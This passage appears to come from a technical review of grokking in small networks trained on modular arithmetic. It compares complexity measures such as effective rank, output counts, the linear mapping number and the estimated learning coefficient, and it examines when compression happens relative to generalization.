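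The rotation algorithm predicts a number close to this, about eight. About four frequencies hold 90% of the Fourier power in the embedding, and each takes up two directions, a cosine and a sine. The average accuracy counts were 7.7 for the embedding, 8.8 for the output embedding and 8.7 for the matrix leading out of the feed-forward layer. The matrix leading into that layer needed 13, more than the frequencies alone would predict.

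The same calculation is unreliable for fully connected networks. Doubling the number of frequencies that hold 99% of the power matched the accuracy count of 90 for multiplication modulo 97, but for addition modulo 113 it gave 106, compared with an accuracy count of 86.

Part of the difference between the two architectures comes from how they encode their inputs. The transformer uses a single embedding for both numbers, a and b. The fully connected network receives them in separate input blocks, so each frequency can take four directions in its first layer, a cosine and a sine for each number. It also spreads its weights over about 45 of the 48 available frequencies. Those frequencies would need about 180 directions at four each, more than the 128 the layer has.

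The loss matters too. With squared loss, the target is 1 for the right answer and 0 for the other 96. Writing such a spike as a sum of waves takes all 97 Fourier components in equal strength. Each frequency accounts for two of them, so if a network matches its targets, leaving out one frequency changes its outputs by

√(2/97) ≈ 14%.

That already exceeds the 10% tolerance. Even a 30% tolerance would allow the loss of only four frequencies. The output count of a network that fits these targets is therefore likely to stay high, even if the network has become simpler in some other way.

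Cross-entropy doesn't require the wrong outputs to be equal. When Mehendale and Chopra trained the fully connected network with this loss, its output count ended at 70 or 81, depending on the learning rate, but it was still about 120 just after the onset, so the narrowing was not part of the transition. When they raised the weight decay until the weights shrank as fast per step as the transformer's, the network grokked sooner, but its output count ended at 118.

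Mehendale and Chopra attribute the remaining difference to the architecture, but they did not add the transformer's components one at a time, so the experiment can't identify which one is responsible. Truong's results suggest that attention is not essential. In fully connected networks that read the numbers through a learned embedding, trained on addition modulo 59 with ordinary weight decay, the median effective rank of the embedding fell from 37 at the onset to 18 at the end of training. Effective rank is a different measure from the output count, but the drop shows that a fully connected network can concentrate its embedding in far fewer directions.

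### The linear mapping number

All of these counts describe one matrix at a time. Liu, Zhong and Tegmark (2023), in *Grokking as Compression*, tried to measure the complexity of the function the network computes. They started from networks with ReLU activations, which divide the space of inputs into regions and apply a single linear map within each. The number of regions is an established measure of complexity, but smooth activations have no sharp boundaries to count. The linear mapping number extends the idea to any activation:

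1. Take two inputs, i and j, and move from one to the other in a straight line, using 21 evenly spaced points.
2. Compute the network's outputs at each point. For each output, calculate r², the share of its variation that a straight line explains. The average over all outputs is L_ij. It equals 1 if every output changes linearly and 0 if every output traces a symmetric arch.
3. Repeat this for all pairs of inputs to fill a matrix L, with L_ii = 1.
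4. Divide the absolute eigenvalues of L by their sum, compute their entropy S in bits and report 2^S.

Because L is symmetric, the absolute values of its eigenvalues are its singular values, so the linear mapping number is the effective rank of L. If the inputs fall into three equal groups, with L_ij = 1 within each group and 0 between groups, this number is 3. A network without nonlinear activations always has a linear mapping number of 1, however large its weights are. Multiplying all the logits by a constant doesn't change the number, so the measure avoids some problems with the weight norm.

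Liu and colleagues trained fully connected networks with 80% of all possible inputs on three tasks: addition modulo 31, composition of permutations of four objects, and bitwise XOR of five-digit binary numbers, which gives 1 wherever two digits differ. The straight lines started from the activations of the first hidden layer. On all three tasks, the linear mapping number fell steadily between memorization and generalization. During this period, its relation to the test loss was nearly linear, whereas that of the weight norm was curved and more complicated.

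On addition and permutations, the number leveled off after the network generalized. On XOR, it rose again and then fell a second time, with turning points at about 15 and 20. Liu and colleagues suggest that the network switched between two general solutions. For each of the five digits, it could handle the pairs (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) separately, which makes 5 × 4 = 20 cases, or treat (0,1) and (1,0) alike, which makes 5 × 3 = 15. These counts match the turning points, but Liu and colleagues did not look for the two solutions inside the network. If they are right, complexity can rise while a network moves from one correct algorithm to another.

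The near-linear relation to test loss is weaker evidence than it may seem. Within a single run, any two quantities that change steadily between the same two events will correlate. The experiments had no negative control, so they don't show whether the number falls only in networks that grok. The result also depends on the layer. When measured from the embedding or the second hidden layer, the number leveled off soon after memorization and did not indicate the coming change. An untrained network is close to linear, so the number starts low and has to rise early in training whatever the network learns.

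The amount of computation required also limits the method. Addition modulo 31 has 961 inputs and about 461,000 pairs of inputs, so covering every pair takes 9.7 million evaluations per checkpoint. For addition modulo 113, it takes 1.7 billion. An experimenter would have to use a sample. The sample size would have to stay fixed because the linear mapping number cannot exceed the number of inputs in L.

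Later work has mostly counted regions close to the data. Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024), in *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, place a small neighborhood around each data point and count the hidden units that switch on or off inside it. In image networks, this local complexity typically fell, rose and then fell again. During the last fall, the region boundaries moved away from the training points and gathered where the network's answer changes from one class to another. The paper also reports this migration in a transformer that grokked modular addition. A lower count near the data can therefore mean that the boundaries have moved without becoming fewer overall. De Mello Koch and Ghosh (2025), in *A Two-Phase Perspective on Deep Learning Dynamics*, relate the linear mapping number to local complexity summed over the whole input space, a total that need not fall when boundaries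 only move.

Patel and Montúfar (2024), in *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, use the ranks of the weight matrices to prove an upper bound on the density of region boundaries near the data. Low rank therefore limits how much the function a ReLU network computes can bend near the data, but a network whose function has few bends can still have high-rank weight matrices.

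### Which count to report

The output count is the best of these measures for a claim about how many directions a network uses, because a growing margin alone can't lower it. A report of the count should include the tolerance, loss, matrix and training step. Effective rank takes less compute and needs no test data, so it suits a curve with many checkpoints, provided the experimenter states the normalization and optimizer settings. Plotting the largest singular values beside it would show whether the leading directions are growing. The linear mapping number is mainly of historical interest until someone tests it on negative controls.

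An output count means little without a baseline. In Mehendale and Chopra's fully connected network with squared loss, it was 116 before training and 123 after training on random labels, so a count of 122 is not evidence that the network learned an algorithm. But their transformers that memorized and never grokked needed two to nine times as many directions as those that grokked. Comparison with runs that never grokked also shows when low rank comes from the architecture. The transformer's query matrix, which helps determine which positions the model attends to, had only four directions in every run, grokked or not. This is because the network produces its answer at the position of the equals sign, so each of the four attention heads uses only one query.

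Truncation needs a control that keeps the same number of randomly chosen directions. In the fully connected network, keeping random directions gave 23% accuracy, compared with 99% for the strongest directions. In the transformer, keeping random directions gave at most 12%. Other experiments force a matrix to have low rank by writing it as a product of two smaller ones. Factorizing a matrix changes the grokking time even without a rank limit, so the control for these experiments is a product of the same form without the limit.

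Training must also continue until the count settles. In Truong's fully connected networks with a fixed weight norm, the effective rank of the embedding at the onset was typically three to five times its final value, compared with 1.3 to 1.5 times in a transformer. Two settings with nearly equal norms had effective ranks of 46 and 48 at the onset but ended at 42 and 12. In some runs with weak weight decay, the effective rank stayed near 22 after grokking and dropped to about 4 much later, so Truong checks that the final value has stopped changing before using it as a reference.

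## Estimating the learning coefficient

Truncating a matrix shows how many directions it can lose before the network's outputs change. The learning coefficient measures how much room all the weights together have to vary around a solution before the loss rises. It comes from singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed for models, such as neural networks, in which many weight settings compute the same function.

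### From volume to a coefficient

Take a solution w\* and all the nearby weight settings whose loss is within ε of its own. As ε falls, their volume V(ε) shrinks as

V(ε) ∝ ε^λ,

up to logarithmic factors. The exponent λ is the learning coefficient. (In this section, λ does not stand for weight decay.) If λ is low, the volume shrinks slowly, so many settings do almost as well as w\* and the weights need little precision. Here are three examples with two weights, x and y:

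| Loss near the solution | Settings within ε | λ | Area when ε is 100 times smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
| x² + y² | disc of radius √ε | 1 | 100 times smaller |
| x² | strip of width 2√ε | 1/2 | 10 times smaller |
| x⁴ | strip of width 2ε^(1/4) | 1/4 | 3.2 times smaller |

In the ordinary case, the loss rises quadratically in every direction. Each weight can then move by about √ε before the loss rises by ε, so d weights give a volume proportional to ε^(d/2), and λ = d/2. Flat directions make λ smaller. Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, interpret 2λ as the number of dimensions the network effectively uses. A smooth change of coordinates doesn't affect λ, so rescaling a ReLU unit's incoming and outgoing weights leaves λ unchanged even if it lowers the weight norm by a third.

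The value of λ depends on which examples define the loss. Musat's two-weight model, trained on the single example 1 + 1 = 2, has a training loss of (w₁ + w₂ − 2)². This loss is zero along a line, so λ is 1/2 at both the memorized solution (0, 2) and the general solution (1, 1). If the loss covers all inputs, only (1, 1) is a minimum, and λ there is 1. Watanabe's theory mainly concerns the loss over all possible data, whereas experimenters estimate λ from the training loss.

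### When the solution with lower λ wins

The theory describes a Bayesian learner, which starts with a probability distribution over all weight settings and multiplies each setting's probability by e^(−nL) after seeing n examples, where L is the average loss. The total probability of the region around a solution is then proportional to e^(−F), where F is the region's free energy:

F ≈ nL + λ log n.

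The second term comes from the volume of the settings with a loss within about 1/n of the minimum, since only these keep much of their probability. That volume is proportional to n^(−λ), and its negative logarithm is λ log n.

The approximation leaves out a constant, which matters when n is small. Suppose a table has λ = 60 and an algorithm has λ = 20, and both fit the data perfectly. Suppose also that the algorithm's region starts out e²⁰⁰ times less probable, which adds 200 to its free energy:

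| Examples n | Table: 60 ln n | Algorithm: 20 ln n + 200 | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 235 | 278 | table |
| 148 | 300 | 300 | neither |
| 1,000 | 414 | 338 | algorithm |

At n = 1,000 the algorithm is e⁷⁶ times more probable. A larger constant would delay the crossover but could not prevent it.

This comparison assumes that both solutions fit all n examples. If their losses differ, nL eventually outweighs λ log n, so with enough data the solution with lower loss has lower free energy, even if it is more complex. A table built for 1,000 pairs doesn't fit the next 100. If it assigns equal probability to each of 113 answers, those pairs add 473 to its free energy, while the difference between the two λ log n terms grows by only 3.8. With new data, the algorithm has lower free energy mainly because the table gives wrong answers. The difference in learning coefficient determines which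 solution is favored only on examples that both fit, as they do during grokking.

### Sampling around a checkpoint

Nobody can compute V(ε) directly for a large network. The usual estimate, which Lau, Furman and colleagues introduced in 2023, measures how much the loss rises when noise disturbs the weights:

1. Start from the checkpoint w\* and record its training loss L(w\*).
2. Repeatedly take a small gradient step, add random noise and pull the weights slightly back toward w\*.
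3. Discard the early steps and average the training loss over the rest.
4. Calculate λ̂ = nβ × (average loss − L(w\*)).

With small enough steps, this procedure samples weights w with probability proportional to exp(−nβL(w) − γ‖w − w\*‖²/2). A larger β, the inverse temperature, keeps the loss lower, and a larger γ keeps the weights closer to the checkpoint.

A short calculation shows why the settings matter. If the loss rises as hu²/2 along some direction u, that direction contributes

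½ × nβh / (nβh + γ)

to the estimate. A sharply curved direction contributes almost 1/2, as in the ordinary case, and a flat one contributes nothing. The contribution is half its maximum at h = γ/(nβ), so the sampler settings determine which directions count. Cullen and colleagues use nβ = 30 and γ = 5, which puts this point at a curvature of 1/6. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, use the same nβ with γ = 300 for language models, which puts it at 10. Their estimates are only in the hundreds for models with millions to billions of weights, and they list such unrealistic values among the method's problems.

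Cullen and colleagues tried different values of γ and the step size on a single trained network, and the estimates varied by orders of magnitude. If the steps are too small, the weights hardly move and the estimate is close to zero, while steps that are too large make sampling unstable. With a low β and a weak pull, the weights can drift to a different solution. Cullen and colleagues therefore keep the settings fixed and interpret only relative changes. Even then, the estimate can change when λ doesn't. The noise and the pull are equally strong for all weights, so rescaling a unit changes which directions affect the estimate.

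Checkpoints taken during training are usually not at a minimum of the loss, so the sampler can reach a lower loss than it started with. This lowers the estimate and can make it negative.

Models with a known λ allow a direct check of the estimates. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (Lakkapragada, 2025) tested linear networks that map 100 inputs to 100 outputs through r hidden units. The theory gives λ = 100r − 0.5r², and a curve fitted to the estimates had the terms 87.3r − 0.43r². The estimates varied with r roughly as predicted but were about 13% too low.

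### The link to description length

Urdshals and colleagues connect λ to the two-part description length of a model and its data. They prove that, for n examples, some two-part code is longer than the ideal code by

λ log n + lower-order terms.

The ideal code requires knowing the true probabilities. In the two-part code, the sender first names a distribution from a finite list, then encodes the data using that distribution. Distributions that occupy a larger volume of weight space get shorter names, with length log(total volume / V(ε)). The best tolerance ε is about 1/n, because a finer list would lengthen the names without shortening the encoded data much. Substituting V(1/n) ∝ n^(−λ) gives a name length of about λ log n, compared with (d/2) log n for an ordinary model.

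The proof assumes that examples are independent, that the model can represent their distribution exactly, and that every outcome has a probability above some fixed positive minimum. Modular addition without label noise violates the last condition because every wrong answer has probability zero. The theorem shows what λ means as a code length, but it doesn't directly cover the standard grokking task.

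Urdshals and colleagues also give a less formal argument about rounding. Keeping the loss within ε takes about (λ/d) log₂(1/ε) bits for each of the d weights. With 1,000 weights and ε = 0.001, that is about 5 bits per weight for an ordinary model and 1 bit for a model with λ = 100.

They tested this on Pythia, a family of open language models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each checkpoint, they found the smallest number of rounding levels that raised the loss by no more than 0.5. Models with a higher estimated λ (λ̂) needed more levels. The relation was close to linear over much of training, with R² of at least 0.98, although the fits leave out some checkpoints. Both quantities rise during training, and plotting the number of levels against the training step gives similar curves, so some of the correlation may come from a shared trend. When they compressed the weight matrices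 by lowering their rank instead, the relation was weaker, and it flattened late in training for the largest model. The experiment supports λ̂ as a measure of compressibility, but λ̂ only rises in most of these models, so the experiment doesn't test whether a fall in λ̂ means a network has become more compressible.

### Memorizing and generalizing networks compared

Panickssery and Vaintrob's hackathon project, *Investigating the learning coefficient of modular addition* (2023), provides the most direct comparison of a lookup table with an algorithm. They estimated λ for networks trained to add a and b modulo p. For comparison, they trained networks of the same design on random answers that were the same for (a, b) and (b, a), so these networks could only memorize.

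For networks that learned to add, λ̂ grew in proportion to p and was within a factor of two of the theoretical value. For memorizing networks, it grew roughly as p². Up to p = 25, it almost exactly matched the number of answers the network had to store, apart from a constant offset. We would expect this if λ̂ measured the length of the table of stored answers. At p = 40, the largest size tested, the estimate was clearly higher for the memorizing network.

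The number of frequencies a network used made little difference to its estimated learning coefficient. At the largest prime, networks had between four and seven circular circuits, but their estimates were within about 10% of each other. A count of curved directions would either grow with the number of circuits or drop to zero, because changing one circuit leaves the others able to give the right answer.

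This comparison covers only a narrow range of p. The memorizing networks reached a loss near zero only for small p, and Panickssery and Vaintrob trust the results for those networks most when p is between 5 and 25, while their addition networks started at p = 23. The comparison also included no network that had memorized true sums and failed to grok, so it doesn't show what λ̂ would be just before grokking begins.

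Comparisons between different architectures are less reliable still. On a sine-wave task, Lakkapragada found that a wide ReLU network that memorized had a lower λ̂ than a linear model that generalized, and attributed this to the ReLU network's many redundant weights. A lower coefficient identifies the better solution only when both belong to the same model.

### A formula for quadratic networks

Cullen and colleagues derive λ exactly for networks with one hidden layer of K squared units, no biases and squared loss:

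λ = K(d + p − 1)/2.

Here d is the length of the input, not the number of weights, and p is the number of outputs. For modular addition d = 2p, so λ = K(3p − 1)/2. The formula requires that

- the network fits the true function exactly,
- every hidden unit is active and the units have no special relations to each other,
- K(d + p − 1) is less than pd(d + 1)/2, the number of coefficients in p quadratic functions of the input, and
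- the loss detects every change in those coefficients.

For p = 53 and K = 1,024, the formula gives λ = 1,024 × 158 / 2 = 80,896. The network has 162,816 weights, and an ordinary model with that many weights would have λ = 81,408. The difference of 512 comes from one redundancy in each unit. Doubling a unit's incoming weights and dividing its outgoing weights by four leaves its contribution to the network's output unchanged. The formula therefore gives a complexity close to that of an ordinary model, whatever function the network has learned.

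Modular addition also appears to break the last condition. The network receives only p² different inputs and produces p³ = 148,877 outputs across them. The formula counts 161,792 independent ways to change the function, but at most 148,877 can be independent on these inputs. Many of the coefficients multiply two different values of a, which never occur in the same input. A training set of 40% of the pairs has about 60,000 outputs, so the same kind of count would give at most about 30,000 for λ, whether the network uses a table or an algorithm.

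Cullen and colleagues represent memorization with a network whose first layer stays at its random initial values. They show that its λ lies between p(2p − 1)/2 and pK/2, or from 2,783 to 27,136 in this example. Their formulas give the memorizing solution a λ no more than about a third of the generalizing solution's, although they describe grokking as a move from higher to lower λ. The two values are not comparable, because the memorizing formula counts only the output weights.

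If many units duplicated each other, the generalizing value would be lower, and with 343 or fewer distinct units it would drop below 27,136. But Cullen and colleagues found that the final λ̂ grew in proportion to width at fixed p, which suggests that wide networks do not reduce to a small set of distinct units. Panickssery and Vaintrob found much weaker growth with network size in a different architecture. The formulas correctly predict that λ̂ rises linearly with p and K, but they don't show that the table has the higher coefficient.

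### The estimate around the grokking onset

The evidence that λ falls comes from measured curves. Cullen and colleagues trained the same network, with p = 53 and K = 1,024, from 100 random seeds. The average λ̂ kept rising after training accuracy had leveled off, peaked before the network generalized, and then fell while test accuracy climbed. It continued to fall after test accuracy was nearly perfect, then reached a plateau. The pattern was similar for other moduli, widths, learning rates and weight decays. Cullen and colleagues describe no negative control, so the fall could also occur in networks that never grok.

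They compared λ̂ with the total curvature of the loss, the sum of h over all directions. The two moved together until the network had generalized, so up to then λ̂ gave little information beyond the curvature, which is easier to estimate. Afterward, λ̂ kept falling while the curvature rose. This can happen if a few directions become sharper while many others flatten, because each direction adds at most 1/2 to λ̂ but can add any amount to the total curvature.

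Panickssery and Vaintrob also estimated λ during training. To keep the sampler from moving to a lower loss, they let it move only at right angles to the gradient. Their estimates, computed from training data alone, followed the test loss. One reader replied that the curve doesn't clearly show when generalization begins. Around that time λ̂ starts to rise more steeply, which the falling training loss might explain. This rise also differs from the later curves of Cullen and colleagues, in which λ̂ falls as test accuracy climbs. Panickssery and Vaintrob caution that the estimate has no exact theoretical meaning away from a minimum.

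### Which solution is preferred and when training reaches it

In the free-energy argument, the preference for low λ strengthens as the number of training examples, n, grows. During a grokking run, n is fixed and only the number of steps increases, so the free-energy formula ranks the table and the algorithm the same way at step 1,000 as at step 100,000. Zhang and colleagues, who also measured complexity by scoring small blocks of weights, use the formula to argue that grokking follows Occam's razor, but it can't explain why the network uses the table at first and the algorithm later.

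Cullen and colleagues accept this point and separate the two questions. In their account, λ determines which solution a Bayesian learner would prefer on the given data, while the training dynamics determine when the network moves from one solution to the other. They derive formulas for the preference and rely on measured curves for the timing. They apply a Bayesian ranking to ordinary training because the noise in gradient descent on small random batches makes it behave like the sampler under certain conditions, though they say that fully connecting the two remains an open problem.

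That connection also can't apply to every case of grokking. In their calculation, the noise disappears when each step uses the full training set, as in plain gradient descent. Gromov's network grokked under plain gradient descent without weight decay, so grokking doesn't require random exploration of weight space.

In Gning and Dohmatob's solvable model, training with more examples than noise inputs and no weight decay ends at the same general solution from almost any starting point. The time needed to learn the informative input is roughly proportional to 1/ε, where ε is now the strength of that input. Making the input ten times weaker therefore delays generalization about tenfold but doesn't change which solution training reaches.

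Lakkapragada tested whether free energy could predict the grokking delay by training 500 networks on addition modulo 53 and estimating λ before and after the transition in the 168 that grokked. The hypothesis, borrowed from chemistry, was that the delay depends exponentially on the change in free energy. The fitted line sloped in the predicted direction, but R² was low. In chemistry, the speed of a reaction depends on the height of the energy barrier between two states, which the difference between their energies doesn't determine. Lakkapragada lists measuring such barriers in weight space as an open problem.

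## Putting the fall in complexity and the rise of the algorithm in order

The free-energy argument can show whether a lookup table or an algorithm is favored, but not when the network moves from one to the other. Curves of complexity measured during training can show the timing, but a single run is hard to interpret. Complexity usually falls after the network has memorized its training data and close to the rise in test accuracy, so the fall could be tied to either event. To tell which, an experimenter needs runs that memorize at the same time but generalize at very different times.

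### A procedure for timing

1. Save checkpoints often. With one every 500 steps, a lead of 500 steps is a single interval.
2. Define the memorization step, the grokking onset and the steepest fall in complexity before looking at the curves. Any smoothing should be centered, because an average over past checkpoints makes a fall appear late.
3. Train many seeds, and keep some back until the definitions are final.
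4. Shift each run in time so that its own onset is at zero, and only then average. Averaging at fixed steps turns sharp falls at different times into one gentle slope.
5. Measure runs that memorize without generalizing in the same way, ideally with the same weight decay.

Mehendale and Chopra come close to this procedure. They defined their timing measure on 15 transformers, then trained 15 more to test it. The steepest fall in rank came 964 steps after the onset in the first group and 850 in the second. On artificial curves, their method dated a gradual fall exactly and an abrupt one 500 steps too early. Any bias would therefore make the lag look too short.

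Their data also show why alignment matters. At step 10,000, the first group's grokking networks averaged 57% test accuracy, with a standard deviation of 40 points. That average described few of them, because some had generalized and others had barely started.

The number of settings tested matters as well as the number of seeds. Truong held the weight norm at different values and recorded when rank stopped falling. For addition, the correlation between the norm and that time was 0.95 across a small initial set of norms, but only 0.29 across a set of nine.

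### When the transformer's rank falls

All 29 transformers that grokked had memorized their training data by step 250, but they began to grok between steps 6,500 and 21,000. Mehendale and Chopra found that the effective rank of the matrix leading into the feed-forward layer fell twice.

Effective rank first falls because weight decay removes the random initial weights. It drops to about 60% of its initial value whether or not the network groks. Those weights have almost disappeared by step 4,000, so Mehendale and Chopra looked for compression after that step. On a curve that starts at step 0, an experimenter could easily mistake the early drop for compression that follows memorization.

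The second fall in complexity was steepest about 900 steps after the onset on average, and its steepest point came after the onset in 27 of the 29 networks. The times of the onset and the steepest fall had a correlation of 0.99 and a slope of 1.02, so a network that grokked 1,000 steps later also compressed about 1,000 steps later. The gap between the onset and the steepest fall had a standard deviation of 506 steps, compared with 4,234 for the gap between memorization and the steepest fall. If compression had followed memorization, it would have come at about the same step in every network.

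The second fall in complexity began about 1,900 steps before the onset of grokking, when test accuracy already averaged 34%, and was 37% complete by the onset. "Compression follows grokking" is therefore true of the fall's steepest point but not of its start. Whether the fall starts before grokking depends on the test accuracy used to define the onset, here 95%. The fall began about 830 steps before accuracy reached 50%, but in 28 of 29 networks it did not begin until accuracy had reached 10%.

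### Rank in runs that had not generalized

Seven transformers memorized their training data but did not grok within 25,000 steps. Their rank fell much less:

| Runs | Weight decay | Final test accuracy | Fall in rank after step 4,000 | Fastest fall per 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 that grokked | 1 | about 100% | 60% | 10.4 |
| 1 that did not | 1 | 8% | 15% | 4.0 |
| 3 that did not | 0.3 | 9–13% | 17–19% | 4.3–4.6 |
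| 3 that did not | 0.1 | 2–4% | 22–23% | 2.1–2.3 |

The gap is large, but only one control had the same weight decay as the grokking runs, and the cutoff at step 4,000 is suitable only for that decay. At a decay of 0.1, two-thirds of each initial weight remains at step 4,000 and 8% at step 25,000, so much of the 22–23% fall is probably part of the first fall. Excluding that part would widen the gap.

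It is also unclear whether these networks would have grokked with more training. Pracher and colleagues found that the delay is inversely proportional to weight decay in the networks they studied. If that holds here, an average onset near step 12,000 at a decay of 1 would move to about 40,000 at 0.3 and 120,000 at 0.1. The controls show that rank stays high before a network generalizes, but not what happens to rank in a network that goes on memorizing indefinitely.

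Rank might also fall simply because training goes on. To rule this out, Mehendale and Chopra compared networks at the same step. They counted the singular directions that hold 99% of the sum of squared singular values in the same matrix:

| Step | Before their own onset | After their own onset | Control with the same decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 77 (17 runs) | 43 (12 runs) | 84 |
| 12,500 | 72 (9 runs) | 32 (20 runs) | 86 |
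| 15,000 | 67 (8 runs) | 22 (21 runs) | 81 |

At step 5,000, before any network had generalized, the networks that would later grok averaged 74 directions and the control had 75. A low rank at that stage therefore did not distinguish the networks that would generalize from the control.

### When the fully connected network's rank falls

In the fully connected network with squared loss, memorization came at about step 9,100 and the onset at about step 12,600. Effective rank first dropped 1% below its maximum about 6,400 steps after the onset and fell fastest about 9,700 steps after it. The fall began after the onset in all 45 runs, which covered addition modulo 97 and 113 and multiplication modulo 97. But for addition modulo 97, the memorization step and the onset each varied by only about 300 steps between seeds, so these runs can't show which of the two events the fall follows.

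The negative controls were five networks trained on random labels. Their rank fell by 1.1%, compared with 10.5% in the networks that grokked. Their final training accuracy was only 84%, so they had not fully memorized their data.

Changing the weight decay provides a stronger test. With a decay of 0.1, effective rank fell by only 0.5%, but the network still grokked at about step 13,400, slightly later than usual. Effective rank therefore does not always track the shift from memorizing to computing.

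### Other signals on the same clock

Mehendale and Chopra tracked several other signals on the same timeline for the 29 transformers. Restricted loss measures how well the algorithm works by itself, and excluded loss rises as the memorized table weakens. The output count is the number of directions needed to keep the outputs within 10%.

| Event | Steps relative to the onset |
|---|---|
| Restricted loss halfway down | −1,970 |
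| Rank of the feed-forward input matrix begins its second fall | −1,890 |
| Excluded loss halfway up | −1,030 |
| Output count halfway down, feed-forward output matrix | −960 |
| Output count halfway down, feed-forward input matrix | −860 |
| Output count halfway down, output embedding | −740 |
| Output count halfway down, embedding | +30 |
| Rank of the feed-forward input matrix falls fastest | +900 |

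The algorithm probably forms earlier than the first row suggests. For restricted loss, "halfway" means halfway between its value 3,000 steps before the onset and its final value. By the start of those 3,000 steps, it already averaged 2.09, compared with about 4.6 for uniform guessing, so more than half of its total fall may have come before then. A good part of the algorithm therefore seems to exist by the time the second fall in rank begins, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that falling rank enables the algorithm to form. The timing fits the view that the algorithm makes the table redundant and weight decay then removes the table, especially since excluded loss rises and the output counts narrow at nearly the same time.

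Other measurements support this order. Manning-Coe and colleagues found that on modular addition, features develop before the transition, so the weights can't simply be shrinking uniformly until then. According to Mehendale and Chopra's summary, Lei and Xu (2026) tracked the network's Jacobian, the matrix of its outputs' derivatives, and describe grokking as construction followed by compression.

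Sivasankar (2026), in *Circuit Synchronization Precedes Generalization*, looked for the algorithm without choosing key frequencies in advance. The method finds each hidden unit's strongest frequency and takes the share s of units that have the most common one. The score is

(s − c) / (1 − c),

where c is the share expected by chance, about 1/48 for p = 97. A score of 1 means that all units agree. In nine runs of a two-layer transformer on modular addition, the score passed 0.8 between 500 and 3,000 steps before the onset, with an average lead of about 1,700 steps.

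The average lead is similar in steps to that of restricted loss in Mehendale and Chopra's transformers, but those took about 12,000 steps to grok and Sivasankar's took about 3,400. The lead is therefore half of the time to onset in Sivasankar's transformers and a sixth in Mehendale and Chopra's. Two of the nine leads were also no longer than the interval between checkpoints.

A revised version, *Learned Structure Shows Up Earlier in the Task's Own Basis*, withdraws the claims that synchronization causes grokking and that it is the earliest predictor of grokking. It also reports that the original significance test was invalid, but does not re-examine the leads for addition. In new runs on multiplication, with about 20 seeds per modulus and a checkpoint every 100 steps, the average leads were 1,960 steps for p = 59, 1,237 for p = 97 and 405 for p = 113.

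### How long compression continues

Truong measured when the embedding's effective rank had completed 90% of its fall after the onset. In fully connected networks with a fixed weight norm, this took a median of 17,000 more steps for multiplication and 18,000 for addition, about as long as the networks had taken to grok. In a transformer it took about 27,000. With a threshold of 80%, the lag in the fully connected networks was about 11,000 steps, and with 95% it was about 25,000, so the size of the lag is known only roughly.

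These figures are consistent with the lag of 900 steps, because one marks the fastest part of the fall and the other marks its end. The same distinction may explain a disagreement with Yunis and colleagues (2024). According to Truong, they report that networks find low-rank solutions just as they grok. Mehendale and Chopra stopped at step 25,000, only 4,000 steps after their latest onset, so some of their transformers may still have been compressing.

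To date the end of the fall reliably, Truong also excludes networks that never fully generalize and flags runs that stop before rank settles.

Truong also calculated how much of the embedding's fall was complete at the onset, as

(r_init − r_grok) / (r_init − r_floor),

where the three ranks are those at the start of training, at the onset and at the end. The result was 87% for a transformer without layer normalization, 25% for the same transformer with it and 66% for a fully connected network. Rescaling the embedding's output alone left the figure at 90%, so insensitivity to the size of the embedding doesn't explain the effect of layer normalization.

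These percentages come from few seeds, and they include the decay of the initial weights, which makes a large difference. In Mehendale and Chopra's transformers, 68% of the total fall in the rank of the feed-forward input matrix came before the onset, but only 37% of the second fall did. A network that groks later can also have a higher percentage simply because its random initial weights have had more time to decay.

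### Why different measures give different orders

Suppose a network's memorized weights shrink by 0.1% per step and nothing else changes. Test accuracy jumps when the weights have lost half their size, after about 690 steps. One complexity measure responds when they have lost 10%, after 105 steps, and another when they have lost 90%, after 2,300. The first measure leads the jump by almost 600 steps and the second lags it by about 1,600, although the jump and both measures depend on the same shrinking weights.

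Something similar probably happens in the feed-forward input matrix, where the output count has fallen halfway by 860 steps before the onset, but effective rank falls fastest 900 steps after it. The outputs can stop depending on a direction well before weight decay removes it, and until then the direction still contributes to effective rank. Part of the gap also comes from comparing the halfway point of one fall with the steepest point of the other. Truong's version of effective rank gives weak directions less influence, so the same change can appear sooner in that measure.

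Complexity can also change differently in weights and activations. Truong reports that Brown and colleagues (2022) measured the intrinsic dimension of a network's last-layer activations, which is roughly the number of independent ways they vary. In some runs on modular division, it rose briefly as generalization began, then fell below its earlier level. In Mehendale and Chopra's transformers, by contrast, the rank of the feed-forward input weight matrix was already falling as test accuracy rose.

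Frequency-based measures also depend on how the answers are ordered. In the first version of the paper, Sivasankar found that synchronization came 10,000 steps after grokking on multiplication, but the analysis had grouped the activations by a + b instead of a × b.

When activations are grouped by the right answer, the order of the groups also matters. Every nonzero number modulo a prime is a power of a single base number. Modulo 7, for example, the powers of 3 are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5. Multiplying numbers adds their exponents, so 2 × 6 = 3² × 3³ = 3⁵, which is 5. A network can therefore multiply by rotating around a circle with the numbers in the order 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5, but its activations look disorganized in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6. For p = 97, Sivasankar's score first crossed its threshold before the onset in all 20 runs when the answers were ordered by exponent, but in only three when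 the same activations were in numerical order.

### What order alone cannot prove

Memorization came before the onset of grokking in all 179 of the revised paper's runs that grokked, and its average lead was longer than synchronization's. As Sivasankar points out, anything that changes while a network fits its training data will come before grokking, so a lead by itself is weak evidence.

A more demanding test is whether networks that show the signal early also grok early. Across 178 runs, the rank correlation between synchronization time and grokking time was only 0.18. In eight of nine tasks, the gap between these times varied more than the grokking time, so knowing when the units had synchronized did not help predict when grokking would begin. Sivasankar's measure also covers only the first feed-forward layer. In one earlier addition run, removing that layer lowered accuracy by 12 points,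 while removing any other component lowered it by at least 88.

Mehendale and Chopra used Granger tests to analyze the order of events in the fully connected network. A Granger test asks whether the past of one series improves the prediction of another beyond what that series' own past provides. For changes in rank, Δr, and in test accuracy, Δa, the model is

Δr_t = Σ α_i Δr_(t−i) + Σ β_i Δa_(t−i) + error,

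and the test is whether the β terms improve the fit. Changes in accuracy helped to predict changes in rank in all 15 runs. The reverse was true in six runs, or four after a further correction for trends.

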